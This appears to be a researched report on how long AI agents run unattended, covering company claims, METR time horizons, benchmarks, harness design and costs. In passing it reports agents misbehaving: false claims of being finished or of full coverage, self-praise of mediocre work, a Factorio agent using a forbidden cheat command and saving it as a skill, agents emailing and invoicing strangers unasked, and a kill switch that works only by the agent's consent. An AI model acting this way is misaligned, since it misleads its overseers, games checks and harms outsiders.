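Monks, a marketing agency owned by S4 Capital, has let coding agents work on its own software for 36 to 48 hours at a stretch, and for several days on larger projects. Wesley ter Haar, its chief AI and revenue officer, gave these figures in Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Staff write the requirements in advance. On a multi-day project, several agents divide the work, test their code against the requirements and review each other's changes.

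Ter Haar says that the agents worked for those 36 to 48 hours while "not making mistakes". He doesn't say how many runs there were, which model the agents used or how the agency checked for mistakes. If the agents review each other's work, they presumably find some mistakes to correct. Monks also plans to use the same set-up for client work, so its executives have a commercial reason to sound confident. His account still suggests that multi-day runs have spread from AI companies to an ordinary business.

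Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments with agents, published a much less flattering account in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 24 hours, a computer, an email address and $350 to grow the business behind a small iPhone app. By the end it had gained five users and no new revenue, and it had spent $99.50 on a campaign that paid testers to use the app.

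The lab chose the 24-hour limit in advance, so the figure doesn't measure how long the agent could have lasted. The agent did nothing for three of those hours because the web browser used up the computer's memory and froze the whole system. The lab found no sign in the log that the agent was aware of the problem. The agent pursued growth for the rest of the day but was not good at achieving it, and its methods got worse as the deadline approached. It changed the app's price six times in the final 12 hours.

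The lab then repeated the experiment with seven models, each with $300 and 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2,797 emails and again earned nothing from customers. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of its time. The one running on Meta's Muse slept for over 40 hours without a break, so it was idle for more than half of its three-day run. The lab stopped two agents early, after they sent unsolicited emails and invoices to strangers.

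### The runs side by side

| Run | Duration | Agents | Human input during the run | Restarts and interruptions | Output | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 at Rakuten, May 2025 | 7 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Refactor of open-source code | Anthropic, about a customer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Over 30 hours | Not stated | "Minimal oversight" | Not stated | Application of about 11,000 lines | Anthropic; details in Fortune and other press |
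| Port of Bun, 3–14 May 2026 | 11 days | Up to 64 at once | One engineer monitored the work and changed the loops | False starts, several machine crashes | Over a million lines that passed all tests | Sumner, an Anthropic employee |
| App business with GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 24 hours, a set limit | 1 | Not stated | 3-hour freeze | No new revenue | Bottleneck Labs |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 7–17 August 2026 | Just under 11 days | Dozens | Occasional remarks, mostly on priorities | Failed attempts beforehand; none stated during the run | 29,511 theorems | Anthropic; Buzzard checked the proof |
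| Seven businesses, August 2026 | 72 hours, a set limit | 7, each working alone | Lab stopped two runs | Long periods of sleep | No revenue from customers | Bottleneck Labs |
| Coding at Monks, reported October 2026 | 36 to 48 hours | Several on larger projects | Unsupervised; staff write requirements beforehand | Not stated | In-house software | Digiday, from an executive |

The durations in this table are wall-clock times, and none of the sources gives the active time. Some runs ended because the agent finished its job, others because it reached a set limit, and two because people intervened.

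### How much an announced run can prove

One genuine example is enough to show that a run length is possible. Since August 2026, it has been clear that a group of agents can work towards a single goal for 11 days. We can't estimate how often such runs succeed, because the announcements don't include how many people attempted them.

The longest of many runs can be much longer than a typical one. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of work. Half of its runs would fail within seven hours, and only about 4% would reach 30 hours. Yet a developer who started 100 runs would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one last 30 hours, and could truthfully report it. With 1,000 runs instead of 100, the expected length of the longest would rise from about 49 hours to about 71, even though the agent had not improved. Companies and their customers now start far more runs than they did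 in early 2025, so the records would have grown somewhat even with the same models.

The people who choose these examples usually benefit from reporting long runs. Anthropic sells the models behind four of the seven entries in the table and employs the people who reported on both 11-day projects. Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts from the Fermat run. Sumner and Anthropic both describe failures along the way, which the 2025 announcements did not, but the projects they describe ended well. A company that spent 11 days and $300,000 on agents that produced nothing would have little reason to publish an account.

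Bottleneck Labs reported on all seven of its runs and released the full logs, so the number of failures is known in that case. Those failures don't show that agents always fail at long tasks, because earning money from strangers within three days is hard for anyone, and a lab that wants readers may prefer experiments that go spectacularly wrong.

The successful runs also gave agents a way to check within minutes or hours whether their last step had worked, which the businesses lacked. Bun had its test suite, the Fermat agents had Lean, and the agents at Monks had written requirements. A later agent could then build on a step without knowing how it came about. Ter Haar similarly says he chose coding because code is precise and rule-bound. The businesses got some replies to their emails, including demands to stop, but no sales to show that a step had worked. The comparison is loose, because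 the models and the number of agents also differed, but it suggests that the record durations may not carry over to plans whose success depends on other people's reactions.

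## Human task length compared with actual run time in controlled tests

Companies mostly announce runs that went well, whereas in a controlled test the tester picks the tasks beforehand and counts the failures too. The best-known results from these tests are METR's time horizons, which have grown from four minutes for a 2023 model to about a working week in late 2026. They measure how long the tasks take humans, though people often mistake them for run lengths. Few tests show how long the agents took, but in those that do, successful agents were at least several times faster than people.

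### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. Its tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Many come from a collection called HCAST. According to *Think Fast* (2026), a study that reuses the public part of HCAST, METR collected 563 attempts from 140 skilled people, who worked in the same kind of computing environment as the agents. METR asks them to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR mostly uses experts' estimates.

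The people METR hires know little about the task beforehand, like freelancers on their first day. METR therefore thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take a professional who knows the project.

The agent then makes its six attempts at every task without human input. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of human task length:

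$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human task length, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and *k* is 1, the formula predicts 92% success on one-hour tasks, 80% on three-hour tasks and 20% on 48-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon would therefore be three hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be about seven minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, because an accurate one would require many more very short tasks.

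A model may consistently complete some tasks at its 50% horizon length and consistently fail others. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR usually runs its tests with two general-purpose harnesses. To check whether commercial ones would do better, METR also tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Neither model's time horizon changed significantly. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million also barely changed the result. This is some evidence against the idea that the harness, more than the model, limits how long a task an agent can complete. But people mostly use both products interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended its test runs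 by offering further help, even though the tests had no user to reply.

### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

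| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, according to press reports |

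Estimates of how fast the horizon grows differ widely. Since 2019, it has doubled roughly every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months but attributes it to METR's original chart, which showed about seven.

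A horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. In the table, the horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, a doubling every 6.3 months. In the 21 months between o1 and GPT-6 Astra, it grew about sixtyfold, a doubling every 3.6 months. That calculation compares results from different sets of tasks, and a new set can change the measured horizon even if the model stays the same. GPT-5's horizon, for example, is 2 hours and 17 minutes in one place on METR's website and about three hours in Lee's list. Still, a doubling time of about four months fits the period since late 2024 better than seven months or 89 days.

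The figure of 89 days also predates a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026 to its regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that keeps the curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of one doubling. A horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles about eight times in two years, so the correction would lengthen the doubling time by only a few days.

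### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a model solves nearly every task, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, because many different curves fit the results almost equally well. The longest task in the public part of HCAST takes a person about seven and a half hours.

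Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's collection. Lee reports that the confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits its own trend lines to METR's data and excludes every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours.

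The November update addresses this problem with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. If METR has not timed people on them, the figure of a working week depends on how accurate those estimates are. The update also includes tasks that require judgment, on which the models did worse. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

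Critics doubt that horizons are much of a guide to ordinary work of any length. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's sample of people is small and biased and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that few of its tasks involve scarce resources or severe penalties for a mistake, and that none involve dealing with other agents. A long plan in the real world would probably involve all three.

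Tests of other kinds of work also show a weaker link between human time and success. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, found that 76% of the tasks that people find hard were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that people find easy. Human time tracked the length of agents' runs more closely than their success. Agents took between 301 and 450 steps on 43% of the hard tasks, compared with 19% of the easy ones.

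Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that agents are much less capable on real research tasks than METR's trend implies. Naam writes that OpenAI's task horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful "4–8 hour" tasks still needed human intervention. These hours probably measure how long the tasks would take a person, because Naam's comparison with METR would make little sense otherwise, and OpenAI's June study of Codex use also measured tasks that way. Even if OpenAI meant run time, the report would not show that agents usually work that long unaided, since people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks.

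### The speed ratio

METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, because they often write code in one go and need to look up less, and many also write code much faster. METR doesn't publish exact run times because they vary greatly with the agent's set-up and the company that serves the model. It says the roughly 1,000 runs needed to test one model should in theory finish in about a day. Hardly any of these runs can therefore take much longer than a day, however long the model's horizon.

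The *speed ratio* is the human task length divided by the agent's run time. At a ratio of 4, a task that takes a person 12 hours takes the agent three. If the next model can do 24-hour tasks at a ratio of 8, the horizon has doubled but the run still takes three hours.

More generally, when both the horizon and the speed ratio grow exponentially, their doubling times determine how fast runs at the horizon get longer:

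$$\frac{1}{T_{\text{run}}} = \frac{1}{T_{\text{horizon}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{ratio}}}$$

If the horizon doubles every four months and the speed ratio doubles every 12 months, run length doubles every six months, but it stays constant if both double every four months.

The ratio of human time to agent run time can change quickly from one model to the next. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The human time for these tasks is the same, so the ratio nearly doubled.

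A faster model can raise the ratio only so far, because part of a run's time does not depend on the model. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of agents that operate computers, measures this part separately as the time the computer needs to carry out actions and return results, including any waiting the agent requests.

The ratio may also fall as tasks get harder. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often solved simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as tasks got harder and budgets grew. METR then had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%. That experiment compares costs, so it is only indirect evidence about time. But if agents lose their speed advantage on long tasks, run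 length will grow faster than horizons.

METR has published another ratio that could easily be confused with this one. It analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated a time-savings factor of 1.5 to 13. This factor is the time a person would need without AI divided by the time the person spends when using AI, and it doesn't include the agent's working time. Suppose someone spends 20 minutes giving instructions, and the agent then works for three hours on a task that would take a person 12 hours without AI. The time-savings factor is 36, while the speed ratio is 4.

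A speed ratio requires the human's time and the agent's time on the same task. METR's horizon and the 42-minute turns in Anthropic's usage data come from different tasks, so dividing the first by the second doesn't give a speed ratio.

### Tests that give both times

Chen and colleagues found that few benchmarks report how long their tasks take people, the figure needed for comparison with agent run time.

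Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is one of the few tests with figures for both human task length and actual run time. METR funded and helped develop it. The agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and try example inputs. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, even on tests the agent has never seen.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or about 6 to 49 times as long as the AI took. The range is wide because nobody timed a person on the task. The best AI versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, and the model may have seen the original code during training. Human task length and AI run time are easy to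 confuse in descriptions of results like this. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presents the project as evidence that AI can already do some "weeks-long coding tasks", where "weeks" refers to the time a person would need.

In a much longer run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks, an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. This is eight days longer than either the Bun port or the Fermat project. A single agent seems to have done the work, since Epoch AI uses a simple loop for all its MirrorCode tests. This counts as one 19-day run on the loose reading, but on the strict reading it was almost certainly a chain of shorter-lived instances, because the harness uses compaction.

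The 19-day run probably failed, since The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the tasks in the largest category. If it did fail, there is no finished program from which to calculate a speed ratio. The agent may also have spent much of the time waiting for slow tests or model responses, because the run cost about $5.70 an hour, less than a third of the $18 an hour for gotree. A cheaper model could also explain the lower hourly cost.

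A long run can therefore be a sign of difficulty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and notes that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. It also describes a 22-minute run of 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent's environment. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

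### Time budgets are not run lengths

Most benchmarks limit how long an agent may work. The MirrorCode paper set no time limit, but the current MirrorCode leaderboard allows seven days per attempt, so no run there can last 19 days. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make existing programs run faster, allows eight hours. A run can end well before its limit, so the limit can greatly overstate how long the agent ran.

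*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives agents three hours for each of 77 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of them, 34 within the first hour. Its median solving time was 24 minutes.

The unsuccessful runs were longer because the harness checks the result whenever an agent claims to be finished, and makes it continue if the claim is false. GPT-6 Astra first claimed to be finished after a median of seven minutes, and on the tasks it never solved it made this claim 24 times on average. Without these checks, it would probably have stopped within minutes. A harness that rejects false claims can extend the same model's run from a few minutes to three hours without making the agent more successful.

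When an agent succeeds, the time limit gives a lower bound on the speed ratio. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 large software projects, such as porting Kubernetes from one programming language to another. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each project, and they give agents two to ten hours. Even if a 40-hour project had a ten-hour limit, an agent would have to work four times as fast as the estimated expert time to finish, so every agent that solved a task had a speed ratio of at least 4.

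No combination of agent and model in that test solved more than 30% of the tasks. Desai and colleagues attribute many failures to agents that checked their work poorly, gave up early or declared the task impossible, and extra time would not have helped those that had already stopped.

### Agents that work for as long as someone asks

Benchmarks usually let an agent stop when it judges the task finished. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) removed the time limits from 222 tasks in 18 benchmarks and measured how long three agents worked before stopping on their own. The median times were 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These medians depend heavily on the mix of tasks, which includes both exam questions and software projects.

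The agents then received the same tasks with an added instruction to work for the whole of a given period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each task had three possible periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median run without a time request | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
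| Increase in run time when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |
| Share of forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |

Users can therefore largely control how long GPT-6 Astra runs, at least on tasks like these. Only four of the 222 tasks included a request for more than 8.3 hours of work, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Astra could follow a request to work for several days.

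Fable mostly ran for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to run. It usually ran past the shortest requested times and stopped early on the longest, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization task, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. Running each model in the other's harness changed the results only slightly, so most of the difference between them comes from the models rather than the harnesses.

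An agent can run for all of its allotted time without working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra had finished a practical task on time. In 11 of them, the agent was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and put itself to sleep until the time was up.

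The extra time seldom raised scores. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, an agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as for the shortest, and it improved on only about a quarter. One exception was a desktop task on which Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

The agents were also poor at predicting their own run times. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, and most of their forecasts were too high. Sol's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8, Astra's by 2.9 and Fable's by 2.6. The agents in the Fermat project also overestimated their run times, by much more. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

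In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked models how long a skilled professional would need. Claude Fable 5 estimated that the professional would take about four times as long as itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long. Both guesses are consistent with METR's "several times faster", but they barely count as independent evidence because these models are often wrong about their own speed.

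Estimating how long a finished run had taken was much easier, as long as the agents could see timestamps. A language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from its history. With timestamps, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the experimenters removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the errors of Fable and Astra rose to about 2.6. Compaction could also remove these cues if the summary leaves out the times, although the agent could still check the computer's clock and the dates on its files.

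## What ends a run and what keeps it going

A coding agent left alone usually stops within minutes, so a run of several days needs a harness that keeps the agent going or restarts it. Developers have at least partial fixes for nearly everything that stops an agent. Some of these fixes replace the instance doing the work, so they extend the run only if a run can include more than one instance.

### What stops an agent

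The context window limits how long an agent can work from one unbroken history. At the pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs, about 1,100 new tokens every 28 seconds, an agent would fill a million-token window in about seven hours of active work, or sooner if its tools returned long results. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's notes on the problem, says that an agent with a full window must give up or shorten its history.

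In an engineering post on harness design, Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills. Some also show "context anxiety", wrapping up work early as they approach what they take to be the limit.

*Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026) describes a run that ended because its context window was full. Five agents based on a small model simulated a year in a shared apartment, one week at a time. Two runs completed all 52 simulated weeks. The third stopped after week 50 because the prompt for week 51 had reached the context limit of only 24,576 tokens. A full simulated year took 33 to 40 hours of real time, so the third run probably lasted about a day and a half.

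That window filled up even though the software compressed the agents' memories. The software kept full records of the five latest weeks, summaries of about 200 words for earlier weeks, and entries of about 50 words for the oldest periods. Compression slows a history's growth but doesn't necessarily stop it, because summaries take up space too.

An agent may also stop because it wrongly concludes that it has finished. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent had to collect everything in an archive. The agent reported 100% coverage when it had found only 15.9% of the items. It had not searched widely enough to learn how many items there were, so it mistook what it had found for the whole archive.

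Other agents keep replying but stop doing anything else. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of a body on a simulated island but no task. After a few hours, the agents became less active and often fell into idling loops. Some answered one automatic message after another with only a full stop.

Hardware and software failures also end runs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of a service for running agents that kept the harness, the agent's files and the session record in one container, an isolated computing environment. If the container failed, the session was lost. Two of Luo's other runs ended in simulated weeks 21 and 38, one because the program became too slow after a restart and the other because of a failure in reading or writing data.

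Some failures go unnoticed. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, the website of a small company that an AI agent operates, points out that a stopped session cannot report that it has stopped. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes logins that failed without any message. Run lengths measured from when an agent was switched on will therefore include some hours when nothing was running.

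The remaining stops are deliberate. Users interrupt agents, and developers set limits on time, tokens, money or the number of attempts. Holloran's software checks his usage allowance before it starts a session. A limit is reliable only if it is outside the agent's control. The agent behind Running Unattended has a "kill switch", a file named STOP, but by the agent's own account it works only because the agent chooses to obey it. The agent's $100 prepaid card and the narrow permissions on its accounts restrict it whether or not it cooperates.

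### How harnesses extend a run

| Method | Problem it addresses | Does the instance survive on the strict reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Full context window | No |
| Complete log stored outside the harness | Crash | Yes, if the same model resumes from the full history |
| Automatic "continue" message | Model ends its turn | Yes |
| Test that must pass before the agent stops | False claim to be finished | Yes |
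| Scheduled wake-up | Nothing prompts the agent to act | Only if the harness restores the full history |
| Replacement agent that starts from notes | Full window, idling, crash or loss of the model | No |

Harnesses usually compact the context when the window fills, but they can also free up space by deleting material. Anthropic offers developers a feature that removes old tool results as the window fills, and another that lets Claude keep files outside the window and consult them in later conversations. Compaction and deletion both require choosing what to drop before knowing what the agent will need. Anthropic's Managed Agents service therefore stores the complete session log outside the window, so the harness can fetch any part of it again. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last recorded event.

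A *reset* goes further than compaction. The harness clears the context window and starts a new agent with only the notes the previous one left. Anthropic's harness used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic found that the model's context anxiety was too strong for compaction alone. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and an engineer dropped the resets and ran a whole software project in one session with automatic compaction.

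Newer models may still need resets. Cloos and colleagues saw idling in agents that had compaction, and their main experiment used the newer Claude Opus 4.7. The agents may have idled because they had no task to finish. They had to keep thinking of something to do on the island, whereas an agent building an application can always look up the next missing feature.

Cloos and colleagues combined three methods to keep their agents running for 30 hours. Whenever the model ended its turn, the harness sent a message asking it to continue. Every hour, the harness ended the session and started a new one. Five minutes before each reset, it prompted the agent to update two memory files, one for events and one for knowledge and techniques. The next session began with the whole knowledge file and a one-line summary of each recorded event.

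Thirteen agents ran in this way for 30 hours each, apart from short outages at the model provider. They climbed hills, built towers and invented sports. On the loose reading, each was one agent with a 30-hour history, but on the strict reading, each was a chain of at least 30 instances that each lasted an hour or less.

The context resets may not fully explain why the agents idled less, because the island also returned to its original state every hour. An agent that had run out of ideas for a scattered set of blocks got a fresh set of blocks along with a fresh context. The paper reports that resets helped, but gives no figures for how much less the agents idled. Cloos and colleagues expect such measures to become unnecessary as models improve.

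### Starting again from notes

A replacement agent can only be as well informed as the notes it inherits. In Anthropic's earlier harness for long coding projects, an agent first turned the user's request into a list of features, and later agents built them one at a time. According to a talk summarised by the AI Engineer conference (2026), the design also included a progress file, a start-up script and a flag for each feature showing whether it passed its tests. The developers stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. In the Fermat project, the shared graph of theorems served as these notes.

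Cloos and colleagues tested whether the notes affected performance. After the 30 hours, they gave the agents measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower, and most agents did better than newcomers without notes. Deleting the entries on one technique made agents worse at the task that required it, while deleting a false belief made them better. One agent had recorded as fact that the island's rock could not be placed, and later found by accident that it could.

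Errors in notes are also common in real deployments. Holloran's agents have written 98 notes on past problems in five months, and some correct earlier notes. The agent behind Running Unattended found two mistakes in its 218 lines of memory by the second day. A plan carried out by hundreds of successive instances would need some way to find and correct such errors, or later instances would act on notes that no longer matched the facts.

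Notes can also pass from one model to another. Xie had Claude Opus agents collect data on Nvidia graphics cards six times, and they accumulated 54 notes. Agents based on Sonnet, a weaker model, then did the same job with and without these notes. The notes narrowed Sonnet's gap in coverage from 6.6 percentage points to 1.1 and cut its average cost from $9.40 to $5.13. The experiment covered only one kind of task in a handful of runs. The notes also contained practical advice, such as which websites block automated access, so the result doesn't show that a new model would adopt its predecessor's aims as readily.

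### Tests, goals and wake-up calls

If the agent decides when it has finished, the run may end too soon, so many harnesses leave that decision to a test or another agent. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too lenient at first, but an engineer could make it stricter by adjusting its instructions. In Xie's earlier experiment, one agent estimated how many items there were to find while another collected them, and neither could see the other's code. Together they found 98.8% of the items.

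*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an open-source harness of the same name that combines three ways of keeping an agent at work. In *autonomous mode*, the harness runs a test after every turn. If the test fails, the agent sees part of the output and tries again until the test passes or the agent reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time. A *goal* stays in force across turns until the agent itself marks it complete. A *heartbeat* wakes the agent at set times. A session also keeps running when the user disconnects, and after a crash the harness can rebuild it from stored records.

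With this harness, an agent worked for 85.5 hours on reducing the number of steps needed to train a small language model, and made 19 verified improvements. In another run, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 played the factory-building game Factorio for seven days. It started 633 helpers, with at most seven active at once, and researched 24 of the game's 196 technologies. It once reset the game world, which destroyed much of its progress and cut its technologies from five to one, but it recovered. Karten and colleagues saw no sign of stalling by the end of the week.

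These runs show that the combination can keep an agent working for days, but they don't show that the controls were necessary. For the training task, Karten and colleagues compared Prime Agent with other harnesses and found that the choice of harness had little effect on the final results. The agents in the Factorio run produced 23.4 million tokens in total, so that run probably also went through many compactions. It counts as a seven-day run only on the loose reading.

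The tools that preserve useful knowledge can also preserve misconduct. In another Factorio run, an agent discovered a command that put resources directly into its machines. It used the command despite regular heartbeat reminders not to cheat, then saved the trick as a reusable skill. An agent in a later session could have used that skill with no indication that it broke the rules. Karten and colleagues recommend that developers restrict what agents can do, independently check the state of the environment, and remain able to undo what an agent has saved.

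### Deployments that last for months

Some agents have been in service far longer than any run described so far, but they work in short sessions. Since the summer of 2026, a small computer in Holloran's home has started Claude Code five times a day to maintain eight of his software projects. The main agent lists what needs doing and gives each task to a helper with a fresh copy of the code. A separate model process reviews each change without seeing the helper's reasoning, and the helper must keep fixing faults until the reviewer finds none.

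Five months of this schedule amount to about 750 sessions. They start four or five hours apart, so each must be shorter than that unless they overlap. The work continues because the notes, open tasks and code are kept between sessions. Holloran approves every change before it becomes part of a project. In one November session the agents proposed 36 changes, and he accepted 33 of them within a few hours. He could therefore redirect or end the arrangement on almost any day.

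AI Village is an older public experiment in which agents based on different companies' models share a group chat and each have their own computer. It has run every weekday since 1 April 2025, according to Binksmith in *How the AI Village works*. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours a day. The organisers hope to run it around the clock eventually.

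After every 40 actions, the Village software prompts an agent to write down what to remember and start a new session. At the pace in Zhu and colleagues' logs, 40 actions take about 19 minutes. When an agent's memory gets too long, the agent has to shorten it, and important facts are sometimes lost. Binksmith mentions agents that forgot they had a Twitter account and never posted again.

Binksmith describes the Village agents as among the longest-running continuous AI agents. This description fits their memories, but their goals change much more often. In a review of 2025, AI Village reports 16 goals in nine months, each occupying the agents for 20 to 80 hours. Even on the loose reading, then, their runs typically lasted only a few weeks. The organisers also send the agents up to four steering messages a week.

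In Project Vend, by contrast, the goal stayed the same. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent named Claudius run a small shop for Anthropic's employees. Anthropic gave it tools for keeping notes because the full history of the shop would have overwhelmed its context window. Claudius started on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and in the second phase Anthropic moved it to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It kept its name and job, but on the strict reading each model change ended an instance, and the limited context window had presumably ended others before that.

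All three deployments therefore satisfy the loose reading but not the strict one, although in the Village a run is much shorter than an agent's time in service. They also show that an agent can pursue a goal for months while switched off most of the time, if its notes are good enough and something reliably starts the next session.

### What a month of continuous running costs

An agent's bill depends on its model, how much history it sends with each call, and how long it waits for tools, so actual bills from recent projects are more informative than list prices. The last column below estimates the cost of running one agent continuously for 30 days at the same hourly rate.

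| Work | Bill | Per agent-hour | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode's 19-day run | $2,600 | $5.70 | $4,100 |
| Agents on the island, five different models | About $8,000 for at least 1,100 hours | At most $7 | At most $5,200 |
| AI Village, with over 15 agents working 4 hours each weekday | About $10,000 a month | About $8 | $5,500 |
| MirrorCode's gotree, 14 hours | $251 | $18 | $13,000 |
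| Anthropic's music program, about 4 hours | $124 | $31 | $22,000 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's post on harness design, which InfoQ covered in *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (April 2026). One agent planned the program, one built it and one tested it. If they mostly took turns, an hour of one agent's work cost close to $31.

Running a single agent for a month without a break would thus cost roughly $4,000 to $22,000. Part of this estimate can be updated when prices change. At the pace of the seven-day Factorio run, an agent and its helpers would write about 100 million tokens in a month, so every $10 in the price of a million output tokens would add $1,000 to the bill. Reading the history at every call would cost extra.

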